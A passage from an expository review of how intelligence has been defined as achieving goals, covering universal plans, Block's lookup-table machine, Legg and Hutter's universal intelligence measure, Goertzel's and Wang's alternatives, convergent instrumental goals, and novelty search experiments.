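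Even the rats with little training did not stop pressing completely, which suggests that habit and goal can both contribute to the same behaviour. How the food is earned also matters. Dickinson and colleagues reported in 1983 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when food depended on the number of presses, but not when it depended on the time since the last pellet. The effect of overtraining has been hard to produce in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts.

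Passing the test also does not prove that an animal represents a goal. An engineer could build a robot that passes by giving its table one set of moves for when the pellets are desirable and another for when they are not. With one food and one lever, this only doubles the table, but the approach becomes difficult when there are many such conditions.

### The cost of storing every move

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed using a planner to produce a *universal plan*, which specifies in advance what a robot should do in every possible situation. An ordinary plan is a sequence of actions and fails if something unexpected happens halfway through, but a robot with a universal plan can carry on from the new situation. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over.

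The obvious problem is the table's size, as it was with the maze robot's table of moves. On a 10 by 10 grid, a table needs 99 entries for one fixed target and 9,900 if the target can be in any cell. If each of the 98 cells without the robot or the target can be open or blocked, the table needs 9,900 × 2^98 entries, or about 3 × 10^33. A computer writing a billion entries a second would take about 10^17 years to finish.

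Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that storing a universal plan as a clever circuit instead of a table usually won't save much space. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, and *a* possible actions, each of which it can take or not take. There are 2^*n* situations and 2^*a* combinations of actions, so there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) universal plans. Ginsberg found that at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits can be built from *g* gates. Different plans need different circuits, so *g* has to be large enough for there to be at least as many circuits as plans. This takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and one action, and about 15 billion with 40 sensors.

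Ginsberg also thought that good decisions often depend on details that no designer would expect. If the baby keeps moving the first block while a person fetches the second, the person might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The choice may depend on whose baby it is. He accepted that stored responses were suitable for things like walking, and that planning for all reasonably likely situations could be practical, but he objected to storing a response to everything.

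Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also show that vision is impossible. The argument shows that an arbitrary function of many inputs needs an enormous circuit, and an image has many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. A small amount of memory also helps, but Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan allows none.

Ginsberg had suggested that stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" would be hard for a universal plan, since nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9! ways. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version, copying any stack of labelled blocks. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the original stack and finds another block with the same label. It moves whatever is on top of that block onto the table, adds the block to the copy, moves the marker up one block, and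 repeats. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and its decision-making circuit had only 152 gates. The circuit doesn't have to distinguish most of these arrangements, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

Chapman's reply weakens the claim that a system without a planner must be enormous, although Blockhead's task was made easier by a visual system that read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. But Chapman also said that finding and exploiting such regularities is most of the work in designing a system like Pengi. He acknowledged that Pengi was limited to one domain, did not improve with practice, and was blind to some new situations. So a designer can often replace a huge table with a small circuit, but has to find a new circuit for each kind of task. The argument continued for some years, and *On the Size of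 Reactive Plans* (1996) refers to exchanges between Ginsberg and Schoppers as late as 1994.

### Whether reaching goals is enough

Block designed his conversation machine to answer whether a machine would be intelligent if it used a table large enough to contain the right response to everything. In his thought experiment, a judge and a machine exchange typed messages for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, and Block imagined programmers who list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that message and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

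The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, so two systems could behave identically and only one of them be intelligent. (Philosophers often call this machine Blockhead. It has nothing to do with Chapman's program except a pun.)

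The usual objection is that the machine is impossible. Even if the judge sends only ten messages, each chosen from only 1,000 options, the table has to cover 10^30 conversations. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that conversation is therefore good evidence of intelligence, because no machine that fits in the universe could pass a long enough test by looking up its replies. This is a good argument about how to recognise intelligence, but Block's claim was about what intelligence is.

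In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan makes a related argument from more ordinary cases of what he calls "shallow success". A student can get the right answer in mathematics by blindly following a procedure. In another example, Mary knows nothing about investment and keeps her house only because she loves it, but house prices rise and her wealth grows faster than a talented entrepreneur's. If intelligence were just success at achieving ends, Mary would have shown more of it than the entrepreneur.

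Someone who defines intelligence as success can exclude Mary, whose success is luck, by testing over a wide range of situations. Her luck would run out if she had to make many investments in different markets. Guan considers and rejects this reply, but it seems adequate for Mary's case. Such testing doesn't exclude Block's machine, which follows a blind procedure, because its table has a good reply for every conversation. Anyone who wants to exclude the machine has to add a condition about how it works or how much storage it uses.

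Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, takes nearly the opposite view of blind procedures. He regards intelligence as a biological ability to survive, and says that reflexes and instincts are "no less intelligent" for being inflexible, as long as they serve the organism. On this view, an overtrained rat's habit could be intelligent. Like Block, Bruiger attributes a tool's intelligence to its designers, so Herbert would have none of its own. But he also counts every living thing as intelligent because it is alive, which makes the concept much less useful for comparing organisms.

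### What a competent agent must contain

Brooks and Kirsh argued without mathematics. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about part of their dispute. If an agent is competent at enough goals with several steps, anyone who can ask it what it would do can recover a model of its environment from the answers. A *world model* here means an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

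The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent observes the whole state of the environment. It receives a goal as an input, and its policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.
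- A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0.

In the proof, a questioner works out probabilities from an agent's choices, so the agent never has to state them. Suppose a robot sometimes slides sideways when it drives over a patch of ice, and the questioner wants to know how often. The robot must first turn left or right, then cross the ice 100 times. If it turned left, it reaches its goal by sliding no more than 30 times. If it turned right, it must slide more than 30 times. A competent robot will turn left if sliding is rare and right if it is common. The questioner repeats this with other numbers in place of 30 until the robot's choice changes. If it changes at around 20, the robot slides about one time in five.

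If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of 0.5, goals of 51 steps limit the error to at most 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps limit it to 0.01. An agent that succeeds half as often needs goals of 101 steps to limit the error to 0.1. For rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability itself, so an imperfect agent may contain almost no information about them.

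Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agents performed well on average at long goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the next action, an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They constructed an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probability in question is. The theorem also does not apply to agents with few goals, because the questioner needs to ask about many. Braitenberg's vehicles and Herbert each had roughly one goal, built in by a designer, so the theorem gives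 no reason to think they contained a world model.

Richens and colleagues present the result as an answer to Brooks, and conclude that a general agent has to learn a model of its environment. If the result's assumptions hold, this seems right for a robot like the one Kirsh wanted in his kitchen, which has to carry out many different long tasks. One assumption is that the agent can observe its whole environment, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, and to less general agents.

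Brooks could accept much of this, because he objected mainly to explicit models, and the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information. As Richens and colleagues say, it does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. The theorem would apply even to an enormous table of moves with good entries for enough goals. Someone could work out the layout of the grid by querying such a table, even though the robot using it only looks up its next move.

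## Intelligence defined as achieving goals in many environments, 1997 to 2010

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which Legg and Hutter include in their collection of definitions. The word "computational" separates choosing what to do from having the strength or speed to do it. If two maze robots run the same program but one has faster motors, that robot will reach the marked cell sooner, but on McCarthy's definition it is no more intelligent. In a 1988 passage that Wang quotes, McCarthy described AI as the study of methods for achieving goals when the available information is complex in a certain way. He expected the methods to be similar for a person, "a Martian, or a computer program".

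In 1997 the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared several kinds of rationality and argued that the one closest to what AI needs is *bounded optimality*, the capacity to behave as successfully as possible with the information and computing power available. McCarthy had said that intelligence comes in degrees, but his definition gave no way to measure them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply a measure that would apply to any possible agent.

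### How Legg and Hutter reached their definition

Legg and Hutter noticed three recurring ideas in the definitions they had collected: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these ideas to define intelligence as "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

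Few of the definitions by psychologists mention a goal, so it takes some interpretation to get from them to the idea of success at one. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from ten definitions of human intelligence, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Legg and Hutter reason that profiting implies an objective, because something has to count as profit. They consider many environments because an agent that has to learn cannot fully know its surroundings in advance. This seems reasonable, but the ten definitions are weaker support than they look, since Legg and Hutter picked them for taking a similar view.

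Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out much that others include. In 1997, a statement signed by 52 experts described intelligence as involving the ability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn quickly. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that a machine might achieve the same effect with abilities that people lack. They leave out knowledge, because a library contains plenty of it and is not obviously intelligent. Understanding and consciousness count only to the extent that they change what the agent achieves. They also accept that an agent working from a gigantic lookup table, as Block's conversation machine does, would be intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments.

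### The formula

To turn the definition into a formula, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent what its goal is. An engineer could build in a goal, but then the agent would have only that one. People understand instructions, but dogs and cats mostly don't, so trainers give them food for doing the right thing. Legg and Hutter also use rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and then takes an action. Its task is always to accumulate reward, which it might earn by winning a game in one environment and by solving a puzzle in another.

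In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, guessing "one" wins half the time, while guessing "none" or "two" wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch.

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence:

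Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its policy. It gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. "Computable" means that a program could work out the probabilities.
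- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.
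- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Without the limit on total reward, the comparison between two agents could depend on the number of steps counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per step. Another gets 0.2 per step for 80 steps while it explores, and 1.0 per step after that. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second has 936. Researchers usually deal with this by discounting, which means counting later rewards for less. But this requires choosing a discount rate, and if each step counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that did not require this choice, so they include only environments that already limit their total reward. The limit also prevents one environment with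 rewards in the millions from outweighing the rest.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but hardly anyone would choose it. When simple environments count for more, agents that assume simple explanations do better on average.

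Averaging over environments also reduces the effect of luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes", but the questioner intends to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A player who has learned nothing may say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the more intelligent answer. Their measure gives the same result because this strange environment has much less weight than simpler ones in which a successful answer keeps succeeding.

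The measure ranks simple agents in a plausible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. But this learner does badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings 16 times as much as resting. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs whenever it can and collects more than five times as much reward as one that always rests. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

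Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, which means knowing what every shorter program would eventually do. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. Writing a 50-bit program for an environment shows that its complexity is at most 50 bits, but researchers usually cannot show that it is exactly 50. Legg and Hutter therefore present universal intelligence as a definition, not a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test based on this definition, which samples random programs from a simple reference machine and uses them as environments.

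### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist collects all the reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
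| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist's universal intelligence is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist's is 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.019, or about 0.22. So the specialist scores higher, despite failing completely in two of the three environments.

On a different reference machine, A might take 5 bits, B 3 and C 2. The specialist's score would then fall to 1/32, or about 0.03, and the generalist's would become 0.016 + 0.075 + 0.15, or about 0.24. Neither agent has changed, but the generalist would now score nearly eight times as high as the specialist.

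Reference machines can differ in this way because each one is like a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in one word, while in another language the description has to include all the rules. Any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other, so the complexities they assign never differ by more than the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters for things with very long descriptions, but universal intelligence gives most of the weight to environments with short descriptions, where a few bits matter a lot. In the example, no complexity changes by more than three bits. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

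### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the effect is drastic for some machines. The paper used a version of the measure with discounted rewards, in which every score lies between 0 and 1.

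In one construction, Leike and Hutter use an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward for ever, and the other leads to "hell", where it gets nothing for ever. They showed that some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for all the others. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001, whatever they do afterwards. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can therefore choose a reference machine on which that action leads to hell.

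Conversely, for any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives no reward once the agent departs from it.

These machines are still universal in the technical sense, because every computable environment keeps some weight. In the heaven-and-hell example, each ordinary environment keeps a thousandth of its former weight, as if its program were about ten bits longer.

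An obvious remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions the possibility of using the universal machine with the fewest states. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the average he was looking for does not exist. They also consider requiring a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

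The theorem does not settle whether ordinary reference machines give very different results in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports sensible results with the first machine tried and similar results after minor changes to it, which is mildly reassuring. But the theorem shows that the formula alone cannot determine which of two agents is more intelligent. Someone also has to decide which environments matter most, much as the designer of an ordinary intelligence test decides how many verbal and visual questions to include.

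Leike and Hutter also proved that a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's choices for enough of the first steps in a table. This works because discounting makes the later rewards almost worthless. Nobody could work out the entries in general, but such a table exists. A program therefore does not need to represent a goal or do any planning to get a very high score.

### Easy goals and Goertzel's measures

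Achieving a goal is no evidence of intelligence if the goal is as easy as a rock's staying where it is. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, an environment full of complicated events in which the reward is always at its maximum, so that every policy is perfect, including doing nothing. Such environments do little harm to their measure, because they add the same amount to every agent's score and leave the ranking unchanged. But a short test that contained nothing else would be useless, because every agent would get the same score.

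Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", is a natural response to this problem, but it is not quite sufficient because a complex goal can still be easy. A rock achieves the goal of keeping its grains in their exact arrangement, even though a complete description of that arrangement would be extremely long. Legg and Hutter's account of difficulty handles this case better. It counts a problem as difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and the rock's simplest solution is to do nothing.

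Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures that were meant to fit people and practical AI systems better. These are general to some extent, but they are also partly specialised for certain goals and environments. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formulas. The first measure is *pragmatic general intelligence*:

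Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. A day may be long enough to judge a cleaning robot but too short to judge an investor. V is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal in that time.

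Legg and Hutter's formula counts a maze with the reward in one corner and the same maze with the reward in another corner as two environments. Goertzel treats them as one environment with two goals and gives the agent the current goal as an input. This input is closer to a represented goal than a reward alone is, although Goertzel's formula does not require the agent to use it when choosing an action.

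The user of Goertzel's measure also chooses the weights. Someone assessing a household robot could give most of the weight to kitchens, and within kitchens to cooking and washing up. This is more transparent than a formula whose weights depend on an obscure choice of reference machine, but a score is meaningless without its weights. Researchers could also choose weights that raise their own systems' scores.

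The second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides achievement by the computational resources the agent uses. A system that achieves 0.8 with 4 units of computation scores 0.2, while one that achieves 0.6 with 2 units scores 0.3. Dividing by computation makes easy goals a more serious problem. A rock uses almost no computation, so it could outscore every computer if even a few goals that it achieves were given weight. Anyone who uses the efficient measure has to exclude such goals completely.

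Goertzel, who later saw goal achievement as only one aspect of intelligence, measured generality separately. His measure, *intellectual breadth*, is higher when an agent's competence is spread more evenly across situations. If the three environments in the example above count equally and the agents use equal resources, the specialist has a breadth of zero and the generalist has nearly the maximum. The specialist therefore cannot gain breadth by getting better at A.

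### Wang's definition and its hidden goals

Legg and Hutter think that limits on resources do not belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as important but separate. (Their measure does favour agents that learn from little experience, and in 2019 François Chollet based a measure on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.)

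Wang replies that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, stated or not, and that people do not usually call it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The rat example is convincing about brain size but less so about time. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so taking a century to choose each chess move would not lower an agent's score.

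Wang therefore makes limits central to his own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that the system has a fixed capacity for processing information, has to work in real time with new tasks arriving at any moment, and is open to tasks and experiences that its designer did not foresee. Such a system may not know a perfect procedure for a problem, or may not have time to use it, so it has to use its past experience to do as well as it can.

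For Wang, a system adapts when it changes its behaviour sensibly in the light of experience, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. Legg and Hutter's player who says "yes" in the thirteenth round would be a good example. But on this view, a system could be intelligent and still fail at nearly everything, if experience in its environment kept misleading it.

Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as animal instinct or ordinary computation. By this standard, the maze robot with a table of moves is unintelligent. So is the planner, at least in a small maze, because it follows a fixed procedure and has enough time and memory to finish it. This conflicts with the usual view that the planner is the cleverest of the three robots. But Wang doesn't think intelligence always produces better results. Instinct is usually simpler and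 more efficient in an unchanging environment, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one.

Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change only its rewards and not its environment. This seems mistaken, because the environments in Legg and Hutter's framework can respond to everything the agent has done. A robot could knock down a wall and find it still down later, though it could not change the underlying rule by which the environment responds.

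Wang's theory includes goals, although his short definition doesn't mention them. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". His AI system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), represents goals as statements that it tries to make true. People give it its original goals, and it derives others from them. If A is a goal and the system believes that B would help bring about A, it can derive B as a further goal.

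Because goals often conflict, NARS weighs each derived goal before acting on it. It assigns every event a *desire-value*, which combines the reasons for and against the event from all the goals considered so far, and it pursues only events with a high value. Suppose a robot has the goals of delivering a parcel and saving power. The desire-value of driving down a long corridor would combine the first goal's reason for driving with the second goal's reason for staying put.

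A derived goal can also outlive the goal it came from. The system has too little time and memory to track where every goal originated, so it processes derived goals independently. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls the result *goal alienation*. A robot that has to keep an office tidy might derive the goal of emptying the bins, and might keep emptying them even when this no longer helps. Wang thinks people came to enjoy music and games for their own sake in a similar way, after these had served some other purpose. He considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system. This implies that a designer cannot control such a system by choosing its original goals alone, because its experience matters just as much.

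Wang also describes intelligence as morally neutral, because the system has no general way to restrict the content of its original goals. He is therefore as permissive as Legg and Hutter about which goals an intelligent system can have. His disagreement with them is about resources, and about whether intelligence lies in success or in the way a system tries to succeed.

### Scoring an agent that has other aims

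A system whose goals change as Wang describes would be awkward to score with Legg and Hutter's measure, because it might stop pursuing reward. In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor raised a more general objection. Suppose a machine is extremely good at making paperclips and has no other final goal. If a tester rewards it for making staples, it will get a low score, but that doesn't mean it is stupid.

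This objection reveals a difference between Legg and Hutter's informal definition and their formula. "The ability to achieve goals" does not specify whose goals. Sternberg's definition, one of the ten they started from, is about getting whatever the person in question wants. In the formula, the environment sets the goals, and an agent scores well only if it pursues the reward. The machine would do well in environments that reward making paperclips, but it would probably do badly in most others, however capable it was. It might collect other rewards if they helped it make paperclips later, but the formula does not guarantee that they would.

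Jessica Taylor suggested, as a rough alternative, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples both need energy, and if they were capable enough, both might learn to harness the energy of stars. An observer could then compare them without preferring either product. "Tends to" refers to performance over many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so one piece of bad luck does not make an agent unintelligent. The proposal also helps when nobody knows an agent's final goal. A mouse's final goals are hard to identify, but it is easier to observe whether the mouse finds food and avoids danger.

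The proposal avoids choosing one final goal as the standard, but it still depends on goals. To identify the convergent instrumental goals, someone has to consider a range of final goals and work out what would help with most of them. They also have to choose that range, which is similar to the problem of choosing a reference machine. Energy will be very useful if most of the final goals considered involve building things, but hiding may be more useful if most involve being left alone. Jessica Taylor noted the related difficulty that a typical goal described in terms of quantum physics may look very peculiar in terms of Newton's physics.

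The original objection also applies in a milder form, because some capable agents have little reason to pursue convergent instrumental goals. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible will not gather energy, and a very impatient one will not gather much. Jessica Taylor accepts that such agents count as less intelligent. This seems odd for a brilliant mathematician who wants only to finish one proof by tonight.

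Some measures of success would also rate unintelligent life too highly. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Measuring captured energy has a similar problem, since forests capture a great deal of it. Jessica Taylor could reply that trees capture energy by one fixed method and would fail in most other environments. This is a good reply, but it requires deciding which environments to consider and how much each should count.

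## Search without objectives and intelligence without given goals, from 2008

Legg and Hutter, Goertzel and Jessica Taylor all proposed judging an agent by goals specified in advance. Engineers often build systems around such goals too. An *evolutionary algorithm*, for example, tests a population of candidate solutions, scores each by how close it comes to a goal, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) suggested leaving the goal out of the score.

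Their reason was *deception*, in which getting closer to a goal leads into a dead end. A Chinese finger trap is a simple example, because pulling your fingers apart tightens it, and you have to push them together first to get free. A search for a maze-solving robot can fail in a similar way if it scores robots by their straight-line distance from the target. If the true route leads away from the target at first, a robot that starts along it will score worse than robots that reach the end of a blind alley close to the target, and the algorithm will discard it. The search then gets stuck, much as William James's iron filings do when they press against the card.

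### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the algorithm in full. It works like this:

1. Test each candidate and describe its behaviour by a few numbers. For a maze robot, these are the coordinates of the place where it ends up when its time runs out.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
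3. Score the candidate by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours among them.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed the candidates with the highest scores, and repeat.

The score is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*), summed over the *k* nearest neighbours μ*ᵢ* of the behaviour *x*. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two end points. If *k* is 3 and a robot's nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, its score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot whose nearest neighbours are 5, 10 and 10 units away scores 75, so the algorithm is more likely to breed from it, even if it ended up further from the target.

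Lehman and Stanley gave two reasons why novelty search need not be a slow way of trying everything. A huge number of different control programs produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than programs. Their algorithm also starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. A simulated two-legged robot, for example, soon runs out of new ways to fall over, and then it can only do something new by staying upright for longer. Novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those produced by a search that rewarded distance.

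In the maze experiments, a simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the target. A neural network used the readings to control the robot's turning and driving. Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with different scoring methods and counted the runs that produced a robot that could reach the target.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to target | Random score |
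|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and the distance-guided search about 56,000. In the hard maze, which was more deceptive, the distance score was no more useful than a random one.

The third maze shows a weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could drive off into empty space, and each slightly different direction took it to a new place. The algorithm could keep finding new behaviours without finding robots that were better at getting round walls. The distance-guided search did no better than novelty search in this maze.

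### Images that people found by accident

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures. A visitor picks the most appealing images from a set, and the program makes new ones by randomly changing the small networks that drew the chosen images. Visitors can publish their results, and others can continue breeding from them. They have bred recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars, although the site as a whole has no target.

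In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set six of these images as targets for the same program. They replaced the visitor's choice with a score for how closely each new image matched the target. The program ran 20 times for each target, with 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations. It reached the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11, and an eye in one. It never reached the butterfly, the skull or an abstract pattern called the warp. Visitors had bred the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images, whereas each failed run generated 4.5 million.

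The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They would score poorly on resemblance to a skull, and Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure would score them even lower. Even when runs succeeded in reproducing the crescent, their networks had 26 connections on average, while the original had seven. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the score rewards fixing one part of the picture at a time, and each fix adds a patch to the network.

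The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody had set out to breed that skull. It was one of a vast number of images that visitors might have liked, and finding any one of those is easier than finding a particular one. A search that aims for the skull and misses therefore doesn't show that the original search was better. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They suggest judging such a system by whether it regularly produces interesting things, and Picbreeder does well by that standard. But a person who specifically needs a skull can't rely on it.

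### Whether this is success without goals

Novelty search has a criterion, since it maximises a number just as a distance-guided search does. The distance score always favours the same place, while a place's novelty score drops after several robots have ended up there. "End up somewhere new" is arguably a represented goal, though an unusual one because it doesn't describe the target.

The experimenters also contributed a lot. Lehman and Stanley say that the program has to check every robot against the target to determine when to stop. They described robots by where they ended up because location is what matters in a maze. When they described them only by their distance from the target, so that equally distant places on opposite sides of it counted as the same, successes in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11. The choice of description did not have to be very precise, though, since the method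 still worked when they recorded a robot's position at 200 moments and when they divided the maze into just four squares. The robots' sensors also indicated which way the target was, although they did so in the distance-guided runs too.

Another objection is that the fault lies in using straight-line distance to measure progress, not in having a goal. An engineer could instead measure the distance along the open route, as a planner does when it numbers the cells of a maze, and then a blind alley would have no advantage. However, measuring the route requires solving the maze. Lehman and Stanley think that nobody knows the intermediate steps to a very ambitious goal in advance, and *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* describes the score as less informative for more ambitious objectives. This seems plausible for inventions that depend on unforeseen discoveries, but the experiments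 involve only mazes, walking and pictures.

A search can reach a designer's goal without using that goal to choose between candidates, and on some problems it succeeds far more often than a search that does use it. This is compatible with defining intelligence as the achievement of goals, because Lehman and Stanley judged novelty search by how often it reached the target. But it shows that rewarding progress towards a goal is not always the best way to produce a system that can achieve it.

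### Forming the problem

David Weinbaum, who also uses the name Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they made a more fundamental criticism of Legg and Hutter's definition. They objected that it starts with an agent that is already separate from its environment and already has abilities and a goal. Because a goal defines a problem, the agent's problem is also given in advance. They thought intelligence begins earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

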